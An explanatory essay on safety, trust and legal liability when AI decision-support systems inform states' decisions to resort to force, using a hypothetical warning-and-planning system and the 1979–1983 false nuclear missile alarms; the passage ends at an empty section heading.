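# Safety, trust and liability in AI decision-support systems for resort-to-force decisions

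## Decision aids for war, and what safety, trust and liability mean

A resort-to-force decision is a state's decision whether and when to use armed force against another state. Governments make these decisions with incomplete information, and have to judge whether troops at a border mean an invasion or an exercise, how an adversary would respond to a strike, and whether diplomacy could still work. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to supply some of these judgements through decision-support systems, which are software that gives people warnings, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

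Most writing on military AI concerns how commanders choose targets and weapons once a war is under way. Erskine and Miller (2026) call for a shift of attention from the battlefield to the "war-room", where leaders decide whether to go to war. Their paper, *Computer says, "war"*, introduces a journal issue on AI and that decision.

Different bodies of law govern the decision to use force and the fighting that follows. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Under customary law, defensive force must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful option would do, and proportionate to the attack or threat. International humanitarian law governs the fighting and binds both sides, whoever started it, so a state can start a war unlawfully but fight it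 lawfully, or the reverse. This law requires each side to take feasible precautions to spare civilians when attacking, and it forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage.

"Proportionate" means different things in the law on resorting to force and the law on conduct during war. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) explains that the test for resorting to force compares the overall harm to the other state with the aims of the defence. That harm includes much more than the casualties from one strike, so a program that estimates collateral damage does not settle whether resorting to force is proportionate.

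Many states and scholars accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. Some would allow force even earlier, during the last window in which it could be effective. On either view, whether a war is lawful can depend on a forecast.

### Support and automation

AI could enter these decisions in two ways. The first is automated self-defence, in which a machine works out a response and carries it out. Cyber defence is the most likely setting, because an attack at network speed leaves no time for a person to approve the response. Deeks and colleagues warn that two adversaries running such systems could be in an armed conflict before either government knew of it. The second is a decision-support system, whose output a person has to turn into action. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska made this distinction in an expert session that Woodcock (2023) recorded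 in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*.

In practice, this distinction can become less clear. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales, told the same session that software which describes a situation leaves people more chances to catch an error than software which proposes what to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises a related worry in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned on military decision aids. A complex system can merge several analyses, each once handled by a person, into a single output. The user can then only approve or reject the whole, and may end up approving it without proper scrutiny.

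AI systems could help a leader detect threats, predict violence and compare options. A system could flag a missile launch or an unusual movement of launchers, and help to establish who was behind an attack. It could estimate the probability that an adversary's preparations will lead to violence. It could also compare the damage from waiting with the damage from striking at a threat that was never real, or look for a measure short of force. Health officials routinely study the consequences of false alarms and missed cases, and Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders considering war do anything as careful. There is therefore a real case for these tools, since a good one might make an unnecessary war less likely.

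Some of these functions are harder than others. Live cyber attacks leave patterns that software can measure. Judging whether a government intends to invade is harder, because it may move troops only to frighten a rival or win a concession.

### How a model learns, and where it fails

Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early versions ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. For example, a rule might raise the alarm if radar and satellite data both showed specified signs. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read the rules to see why. Machine learning replaces the written rules with a statistical model, in effect a very large formula whose numbers a computer adjusts using examples.

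Suppose the task is to recognise missile launches in satellite images. People first label thousands of past images "launch" or "no launch". For each image, the model produces a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the image shows a launch. At the start these estimates are little better than guesses. A formula called the loss function scores the errors, so that for an image labelled "launch", an estimate of 0.2 adds far more to the loss than one of 0.9. The computer slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers to lower the total loss, and repeats this many times. The trained model reproduces the human labels well on images like those in the examples.

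The language models behind chatbots learn in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model predicts the next word, the computer compares the prediction with the word that follows, and the loss falls as the predictions improve. Developers then refine the model with further examples and human feedback. This training favours likely text, which can be false.

The weakness is that a new scene may not be like those in the examples. The launch detector will still return a number, possibly a high one, for a kind of scene that was missing from its training. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026), a study of safety in resort-to-force decisions by two engineering scholars, applies this point to war. A model trained on peacetime data, labelled by people with civilian uses in mind, will face unfamiliar inputs when an adversary starts moving towards conflict,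 which is also when a leader would most want its advice.

More data would be of limited help. States have launched relatively few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances vary so much that one may be a poor guide to the next. Adversaries also deceive, which, as the ICRC notes, can quickly make training data obsolete. Assaad and Williams grant that the newest large models cope much better with unseen data than their predecessors did. It is hard to know how much better they would cope on the brink of a war, because the only realistic test is the crisis itself.

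Finding the cause of an error is also difficult. A large model may contain billions of adjustable numbers, none of which on its own corresponds to a reason that a person could read and dispute. Engineers call such a model opaque, or a "black box".

### What is known of present use

In January 2026 Assaad and Williams knew of no AI-enabled decision-support system in use for resort-to-force decisions, "except indirectly through intelligence collection and analysis". Trials had come closer to such use. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the security consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces had tested models for anticipating an adversary's attacks. However, the contractors' tool forecast Taliban attacks in a war that was already under way.

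The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the AI tools that officials and journalists have described since are mostly for use on the battlefield. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which US officials called a decision-support program for choosing targets and weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that such targeting systems do not address the bigger question of whether more and faster strikes bring victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

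*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident that spring in which an intelligence report circulated across the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to combine public material with secret signals intelligence. Aircraft were already on their way when officials checked again, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

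The story rests on four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. US Central Command did not immediately comment. Nobody can say how Beijing would have responded to a boarding, so the remark about war is an informed guess. How the error spread is better evidence. An analyst used the chatbot, which is the kind of indirect use that Assaad and Williams had set aside as an exception. Yet its output led the United States to send aircraft against a ship belonging to a nuclear power with which it was not at war. The distance between the software and the leader is therefore a poor guide to how much the software can influence events.

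Such use can spread without any government choosing to build a war-room system. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) described a US defence platform, GenAI.mil, that already gives staff access to commercial chatbots. Greenbaum notes that US agencies have no common standard for checking what AI tools produce. Because deliberations about war are secret, the lack of any public record of direct use is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

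Erskine and Miller call direct use "imminent and inevitable". They argue partly by analogy. Courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on AI to assess risks, and assessing risks is much of what leaders do before a war. States also believe that they must match their rivals' capabilities, and suppliers are pushing for wider use. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, three developers of large language models, each made agreements that opened their models to US defence or security work. Their partners advertised help with strategic planning and high-pressure decisions. Diplomacy does little to slow adoption, since negotiations over military AI have dealt mostly with weapons and seldom with advice to leaders.

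These are good reasons to expect wider use, but they do not make it inevitable, and the same article later calls its own forecast speculative. Deeks and colleagues called government adoption inevitable in 2018, and eight years later the public evidence still consists of trials and intelligence work. Governments can also refuse wider use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement covers the final decision and leaves open what software may contribute to it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the nuclear command system could give leaders false confidence in their information.

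### Safety, trust and four ways of answering

Assaad and Williams adopt the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes, and they count an unnecessary resort to force among those outcomes. Safety is broader than reliability, because a system can contribute to a disaster even when every component works. A sensor may correctly report that tanks are moving, a model may correctly classify the movement as unusual, and a government may still attack a neighbour that was holding an exercise. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm when outside conditions are unfavourable. For instance, an over-sensitive warning model may only annoy its operators in a quiet year but become dangerous in a crisis. Reducing its sensitivity does not simply solve the problem, because missing an attack is also an undesirable outcome.

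Trust is a person's or organisation's confidence that a system will be reliable in its intended use, even though its failure could harm them. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. People who trust a system too much stop looking for errors, while people who trust it too little ignore correct warnings. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, leads people to trust too much. People normally learn to calibrate their trust through practice. A weather forecaster gets this practice by checking each day whether the previous day's model was right, but a head of government gets little, because they may face only one decision about war in their career.

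Liability means having to answer in law, and it can fall on different parties:

- A state answers to other states under the international rules on state responsibility, and may owe reparation for a wrongful use of force. If it acted on a mistake of fact, such as a false belief that an attack was under way, the outcome may depend on the standard of care, meaning how much effort it had to make to avoid the error.
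- An individual answers under criminal law, where a prosecutor has to prove what that person did and, as a rule, what he or she knew or intended.
- The company that supplied the software may answer under civil law, if a customer or an injured person claims damages.
- An official answers to parliament or the public, through inquiries, dismissal and elections. This is political accountability, and it can follow even where no court has jurisdiction.

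One form of accountability does not guarantee another. A state might pay compensation without any official facing trial, or voters might remove a government even though no court ever examines its war.

The ICRC agrees with Assaad and Williams that software cannot bear any of this responsibility, because people choose to build it, buy it and act on it. But the ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. If a minister could not have known that a warning was false, and neither the analyst nor the developer could have foreseen the error, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

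Safety, trust and liability may therefore fail together. A model given a situation unlike its training data may produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Officials cannot see how the model reached that answer, so they judge it by the model's past record or polished wording, trust it more than they should, and base a decision on it. The same opacity later makes it hard for investigators and courts to establish who should have caught the error. If failures do happen this way, testing the software alone cannot show that it is safe. The assessment needs to cover the socio-technical system, meaning the people, organisations, procedures and technology whose interaction produces the result.

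The sequence can be interrupted, as in the case of the Chinese ship, when aircraft were already in the air because of an error before somebody checked. The sequence may also overstate the importance of opacity. People can over-trust a simple machine that its engineers understand, and secrecy or legal immunity may shield those responsible even when everyone knows exactly what went wrong.

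## A hypothetical warning and planning system

Assaad and Williams knew of no decision-support system in direct use for decisions about war, so they imagined one. They based its features on two Cold War crises and on Lavender, a tool the Israeli military has used to identify targets in Gaza. Their scenario focuses on subtler influences on the people involved, rather than on a leader simply following a machine's output in favor of war, because subtler influences are harder to trace afterwards.

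The imagined system contains three groups of models:

- Warning models process data from sensors spread over a wide area, which pick up missile launches, weapons fire and extra traffic on strategic routes. Developers train these models on labelled examples, and the models flag departures from peacetime.
- Outlier models sort through intelligence, news reports, policy briefs and transcripts of communications. Nobody labels this material. The models look for patterns in it and pick out whatever does not fit.
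- Strategy models suggest how to use force effectively. They draw on maps, information about military resources and data on the adversary's movements.

The warning and outlier models feed a single threat analysis, which goes to both the leader and the strategy models. The leader also has human advisers and does not have to use the system.

### One false signal

Suppose that a neighbouring state moves missile launchers by rail for an exercise. Trackside sensors detect the trains correctly, but the warning models raise an alert because their peacetime examples include few such trains. Passers-by have also filmed the trains, news sites carry the clips, and the outlier models flag the sudden burst of reports. These models flag anything unusual, so a flood might have triggered them too. The threat analysis now contains two alerts, with no indication that both come from the same trains.

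An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that the neighbour was preparing an attack was 1 in 100 before the alerts, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each alert is 20 times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is. One alert multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. If the software treats the second alert as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 20 again, giving 400 to 99, or about 80%.

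The leader therefore reads that an attack is likely. The strategy models have taken the same 80% figure as an input. They use peacetime civilian data to predict where the launchers will go next, and they suggest striking a rail junction before nightfall. The warning and the plan seem to support each other, but the plan adds no evidence that an attack is likely, because it is based on the warning. An adviser who has read the same threat analysis may well agree with both.

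### Working parts and a wrong picture

The 80% figure is an emergent property, meaning that the whole system produces it but no single part does. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which summarises Leveson's work, explains that safety is also emergent because it depends on how software, people and institutions act together. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller, human or automated, has an inaccurate picture of a process. Here, the leader believes that a neighbour is about to attack when it is actually holding an exercise. Even a careful leader with that belief may order something dangerous, or fail to do something that would have kept the peace, such as telephoning the neighbour.

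Assaad and Williams use the term interactive complexity for the way an error in one component can spread to others that depend on it. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of components. Doubling the components from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

They pair this with nonlinear complexity, in which an error and its effects are not related in a direct or proportionate way. Alert thresholds are one possible cause. If the analysis changes from "watch" to "alert" at a score of 0.70, a slightly noisier sensor could trigger an alert by moving the score from 0.69 to 0.71. Feedback is another. If the government puts its forces on alert, the neighbour may do the same, and the sensors will then detect activity that seems to confirm the original warning. Dobbe describes a similar loop in policing, where officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods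 they already patrol heavily, and developers may then train the next crime-prediction model on those arrests.

Assaad and Williams expect misinformed decisions to follow, particularly in the "grey zone" between peace and war. States operating there use coercion that would not normally bring a military response, and they often hide who is responsible. Someone labelling training data still has to put each event into a category, even when experts would disagree about which one.

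This kind of complexity makes it hard to judge how much to trust the system, because agreement between its parts is normally a good reason for confidence. In the example, the leader grows more confident after seeing the same set of trains in the sensor alert, the news alert and the plan. Afterwards each team can show that its own part worked, since the trains were real and unusual and there was a burst of news reports. The error arose from combining the two streams, so an inquiry looking for a broken component might not find one.

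Integrators, who fit a new system into a government's existing organisation and technology, may be the people best placed to catch such an error. According to *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), research and public debate tend to concentrate on developers and users, and integrators get little attention if they do their job well. An inquiry that also overlooked integrators could question the modellers and the leader without asking who connected the two alerts.

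### Outputs without reasons

If the leader asks why a learned model gave a figure of 80%, an engineer has no written rule to point to. Assaad and Williams call this software complexity and describe its effect as a loss of knowledge about how the system produces its outputs.

They argue that this loss tends to push users towards trusting the system either completely or not at all. Training could help users calibrate their trust, but the trainers would need to know how the system behaves in the situations its users will face. Trainers are unlikely to know this about a system meant for the brink of war.

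Outcomes may not correct the users' trust either. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice with encryption. If a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, which can reveal the failure. Bad advice about starting a war may never be proved wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the leader waits and the launchers withdraw, everyone learns that the warning was false. But if the leader destroys the launchers, supporters of the strike can say that it prevented an attack, and a false warning may improve the system's reputation.

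Opacity also hampers the later search for fault. If somebody has saved the exact version of a model and its inputs, investigators can run it again, but they may only get the same number without an explanation. Some models would not reliably reproduce the number. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as non-deterministic, so the same question can produce different answers. Opacity is also a problem for the leader at the time of the decision. A government has to justify using force legally, morally and militarily, and Assaad and Williams point out that this is much harder if nobody knows how the supporting information was produced.

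### Old and new data on one map

Assaad and Williams attribute what they call dynamic complexity to the speed and scale of AI. A system of this size gathers more data than any person could read, from many places and with different delays. In the example, the trackside sensors might report within seconds, while a satellite image is forty minutes old. A translator may have taken two days to process an intercepted call ordering missile crews back to base. The threat analysis combines these reports and shows crews and launchers moving at the same time, when in fact the crews had gone home before the trains left. Assaad and Williams warn that a recommendation based on such an analysis may rest on "disparate and potentially unquantified pasts", and may be inaccurate or irrelevant by the time the leader sees it.

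The data also differ in origin. Large technology companies outsource much of their labelling to workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines, who are unlikely to know what extra traffic on a particular foreign railway means. Developers often reuse a dataset for a purpose its makers did not intend, and poor documentation makes it difficult to adapt.

A leader is more likely to treat everything on a map as current if the map looks live. Fault is also harder to establish, because investigators need to know when each item was collected, when it arrived and who labelled it, and some of the sensors may also serve other systems with other owners. Without records of these details, an inquiry could not establish what a careful official might have known when the leader gave the order, and a finding of negligence would usually depend on that.

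The three complexities overlap, and all of them existed in some form before AI. For example, staff officers have long put old and new reports on the same map. But an officer who does this by hand has a chance to notice the dates. An automated system can merge thousands of items without anyone seeing them separately, then pass the result directly to another model.

### Is the unpredictability bounded?

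Assaad and Williams offer some reassurance, arguing that an AI system's unpredictability stays within the bounds of the system's purpose and capabilities. They cite Assaad (2022), *A proposed risk categorisation model for human-machine teaming*, a seven-page workshop paper that appeared five months before ChatGPT's release.

The claim works well for a narrow model. A launch detector may give a wrong number, but it cannot propose a blockade, so engineers can prepare for false alarms and missed launches. Even here, the bound applies only to the outputs, not to their consequences. A false reading of 0.97 is well within the detector's purpose but could still help start a war.

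General-purpose models are a harder case, because the user supplies the purpose with each request. An official could ask the same model to summarise an intercept and then to draft a plan of attack. The developer's stated purpose may not limit how the model is used either. Erskine and Miller recount that Meta's rules prohibited military uses of its Llama models, while the company let defence partners adapt them under looser policies. One partner, Scale AI, then introduced a military version called Defense Llama. A model's capabilities do limit its use, but that helps with planning only if somebody knows what those capabilities are, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose model.

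A government could restore some of the bounds by restricting the model to a fixed set of answers and keeping it disconnected from all other systems. The model would then be more like the launch detector, but it would lose much of the flexibility that makes such models attractive. These restrictions would also be awkward for the strategy models in the imagined system, which are meant to generate suggestions.

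Assaad and Williams's own account of emergence raises a deeper difficulty. In the example, every model stayed within its purpose, yet together they misidentified an exercise as a probable attack. Limiting each model therefore does not guarantee limits on the whole system. The reassurance holds for the outputs of narrow models but not for the whole socio-technical system, which is the level at which Assaad and Williams want safety judged.

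### Who answers for the strike

Suppose the leader orders the strike, and the neighbour turns out to have been only holding an exercise. Assaad and Williams say that investigators can trace the failure through the system's whole life cycle, from design to deployment. But in discussing the false missile warning that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, they place liability "ultimately" with whoever would have made the final decision to use force, because no force would have followed without that decision.

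The life-cycle approach comes from *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), which adapts it from Australian law on heavy road vehicles. Under this law, everyone involved with a shipment has a duty to make their own activities safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. After an accident, investigators examine the whole supply chain to find who breached that duty, and a breach can lead to civil or criminal proceedings. A company that set an impossible timetable may therefore face proceedings along with the exhausted driver. The paper proposes similar duties for military teams of people and machines. The table applies some of them to the imagined system.

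| Stage | Duty proposed by Walker-Munro and Assaad | Possible breach in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Examine whether each automated function suits its purpose | The developer automates strategic advice without asking whether peacetime data can support it |
| Testing | Test across all proposed environments, and attach warnings about hazards that nobody can fix | The developer tests on quiet months and gives no warning about crises |
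| Contract | State the intended scope and disclose all possible safety issues | The supplier does not mention that the system can count one event twice |
| Service | Test for the intended use, and let only competent people operate the system | The ministry relies on the supplier's tests and gives staff an afternoon's training |
| Deployment | Make sure that a human decision-maker can intervene at any time | Officials tie the plan to a deadline that leaves no time for questions |

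Walker-Munro and Assaad stress that one person's responsibility does not shrink when someone else's grows, so several people can each be fully responsible. On this view, the two positions are compatible as long as "ultimately" means that the leader answers as well as the others, not instead of them.

Assaad and Williams reason that there would have been no strike without the leader's order. This is true, but it does not settle the matter, because there might have been no order without the double counting either. The same test therefore also picks out whoever failed to prevent the double counting. The leader differs from that person in having the authority to refuse.

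Even that authority can be more limited than it seems. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* includes a case study of an English local authority that used software to predict which older residents were likely to fall. The project team kept reminding one another that staff, not the software, decided what care people received, but the predictions had already shaped the list of people staff would call. In the imagined system, the threat analysis could similarly determine what the leader sees and which options come with it. Walker-Munro and Assaad ask whether a person really makes the decision if a machine has presented the situation so that only one option looks reasonable.

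The leader's authority is still a good reason to hold them politically accountable, but it is a weaker basis for criminal punishment. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, in connection with autonomous weapons, that criminal punishment generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. A leader who honestly believed the warning and took sensible steps to check it might have acted with none of these.

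### How much can a leader check?

Walker-Munro and Assaad hold that a human is liable for failing to verify misleading data by some other means, even if a programming error produced it. Their example is a pilot who relies on an automated system and bombs a target without looking at it first.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, approaches the question through a formula from American negligence law:

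B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the expected loss, P × L. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a war that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so under the formula it would be negligent to skip any precaution that removes the risk for less than that.

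Some of the extensive checking this seems to demand is impossible. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it can detect tumours that doctors cannot see, then asks a doctor to verify its findings, a burden that approaches infinity. A leader with ten minutes cannot recalculate a probability from a million sensor readings either, but can ask whether the two alerts have a common source, contact the neighbour or wait for another satellite pass. A duty to verify is fair only if it requires checks like these, not an audit of the model.

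Htin would put more of the burden on the system's developer and the organisation that deploys it. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer had been negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers can often prevent an error more easily than every later user can catch it.

Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge that chains of responsibility have limits. Military and commercial secrecy can block access to evidence, and a judge may not be able to understand the software even with full access to it. Developers may also have a "state of the art" defence, which excuses defects that no reasonably practicable test could have found at the time. Nobody may be able to test a warning system realistically before a crisis, so the developer might be excused for the failures that matter most, leaving liability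 with the people who acted on the warning.

### The moral crumple zone

A human operator with limited control may then take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this effect after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft. One wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started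 again.

The official French report described several causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not on this plane. Elish attributed this focus on the pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. The autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. No certificate covered the interaction between the pilots and the automation, so officially only the pilots could have failed. Developers of the hypothetical warning system could create the same situation if they certified each model separately and left the leader to deal with the combination.

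Elish also discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there shut off cooling pumps after their instruments misled them about the water level, and newspapers blamed human error.

Elish acknowledges limits to her argument. She studied public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also notes that not every complex system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, following months of inquiries. Elish expects crumple zones to form immediately after highly publicised accidents, and a war started by mistake would be such an accident. Blame can also lead to prosecution. Htin recounts that after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018,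 the company reached a civil settlement with the family, while the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide.

A head of government does not fit Elish's description very well. Pilots and safety drivers work with systems that other people chose, whereas a leader can reject a system, change the rules for its use or demand a second source. The analyst or duty officer who passed the threat analysis upwards is more likely to end up in the crumple zone. That person might be in the same position as the social workers Htin describes, who get the blame if they override a risk score and a tragedy follows, and also if they accept a score that turns out to be biased.

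Blame can also shift towards the machine. *New Publication*, from the University of Zurich's DSI, refers to studies in which people blamed AI systems in certain contexts, which could reduce the accountability of owners, users and designers. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders could get off the "moral hook" if the public comes to see software as a responsible agent.

Assaad and Williams's position is therefore most convincing when applied to the government's earlier decision to install the system, rather than to the order to strike. Officials chose a system that nobody could test in a real crisis, when they had time to take advice and could realistically have refused. If the supplier had disclosed that it trained and tested the models only on peacetime data, the government could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable. It is fair to hold political leaders responsible for installing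 the system, even if they could not have found the error in the final ten minutes.

### Human advisers are fallible too

A sceptic could object that people are black boxes too. An intelligence chief may be unable to explain a hunch and may rationalise it afterwards. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that humans have "bounded rationality", meaning that their knowledge and capacity to reason are limited. According to the UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), the speed and quantity of military data now exceed what people can process. Assaad and Williams illustrate excessive trust with a case that involves no AI, in which American depth charges were exploding around a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They point out that the commander might simply have accepted an adviser's interpretation of the explosions.

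The objection is right that decision-support systems can be useful without being perfect. They should be compared with how governments decide now, and a system that corrected a poor analyst's error could prevent a war. It would be a mistake to reject software merely because its reasoning is opaque, since people's reasoning is opaque too.

The best reply is that people and software fail in different ways, and governments have more practice dealing with human failures. A leader can ask an adviser what they saw, how sure they are and what would change their mind. A chatbot will also answer such questions, but its answer may not describe how it arrived at its first output. An adviser can resign or face an inquiry, which gives them a personal reason to admit doubt. But advisers also have reasons to flatter a leader or hide a mistake, so this advantage is limited.

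A stronger argument is that human advisers' errors can be more independent. Suppose two advisers each misread one crisis in ten. Both will be wrong in one crisis in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but in one in ten if they both accept the same threat analysis and it is wrong that often. Human advisers can also share an error, for instance when they rely on the same informant. But a government can choose advisers with different sources and backgrounds, while copies of one model will tend to repeat its errors in every office that uses it.

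In the imagined system, human advisers are a safeguard only if they get some of their information from sources other than the AI. This may become harder to arrange. Müller and colleagues describe how AI could take over work at every level of analysis, from spotting vehicles in images, which junior staff do now, to preparing scenarios, which senior analysts do. A government that replaced all these people would still have advisers, but they would have little to check the threat analysis against.

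## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1983

Governments relied on computers to detect the start of a war long before they had machine learning. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet early-warning systems gave several false warnings of nuclear attack, and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe them. If the officers had believed them, their leaders would have had to decide whether to resort to force with almost no time to check anything.

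US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American alarms for Congress. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a system in which satellites would first detect the heat of rocket motors and ground radars would then pick up the missiles themselves, in some cases several minutes later. The designers wanted two kinds of sensor that relied on different physics, because a natural event that resembles a launch in infrared is unlikely to also appear on radar as a missile.

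Most of the sensor data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers passed the results to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Both also received some of the sensor data directly. Duty officers at these posts conferred whenever something looked like a launch. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A further conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

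In 1979, duty officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Only four events between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. One was a spent rocket falling out of orbit, and another was a Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path. The other two were false alarms from NORAD's computer system.

### Test data in the live system

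On 9 November 1979, shortly before 9 a.m. according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet strike. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board. The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

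The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, shows that software simulating a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test and that its output somehow reached the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the output got there.

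The simulation was realistic and appeared on several screens at once, so the display gave officers little reason for doubt and they had to look elsewhere for evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that people were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the radar sites detected no missiles.

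### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon rose to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose screens were clear, but still ordered bomber crews to start their engines so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. Twelve minutes after the first display, false missiles appeared on screens at the Pentagon too. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

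Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the warning within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the error, and NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. The message format made the fault dangerous, because the same fault would have produced nonsense if the line check had looked nothing like a warning.

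In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the same device had already produced a six-second false display on 28 May. After the 3 June alarm, NORAD added software to catch the error and ran the live system in the same configuration to find its source, although a test had caused the November alarm seven months earlier. On 6 June the false warning recurred. The new software did not catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

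The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the management behind these failures. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), describes a computer upgrade that was five years late. Eight contractors and four contract offices had shared the work, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also made NORAD use standard military computers that were poorly suited to processing warnings in real time. GAO blamed the delays on these decisions, and the false alarms on faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages.

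According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November 1979 alarm but was refused for lack of funds. The faulty testing procedure was therefore partly the result of a funding decision.

### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on overnight duty in a bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. Soon after midnight the system signalled the launch of an American missile, then four more. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead.

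Petrov's training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed far too few. He also did not completely trust the satellite system, which was fairly new, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But radar could have detected the missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so at first he had to judge without it. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

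Petrov's trust in the system was well calibrated that night, but his argument from the small number of missiles reported would be risky as a general rule. An adversary who knew that Soviet officers dismissed warnings of small attacks could have begun with a small attack.

### How much an alarm is worth

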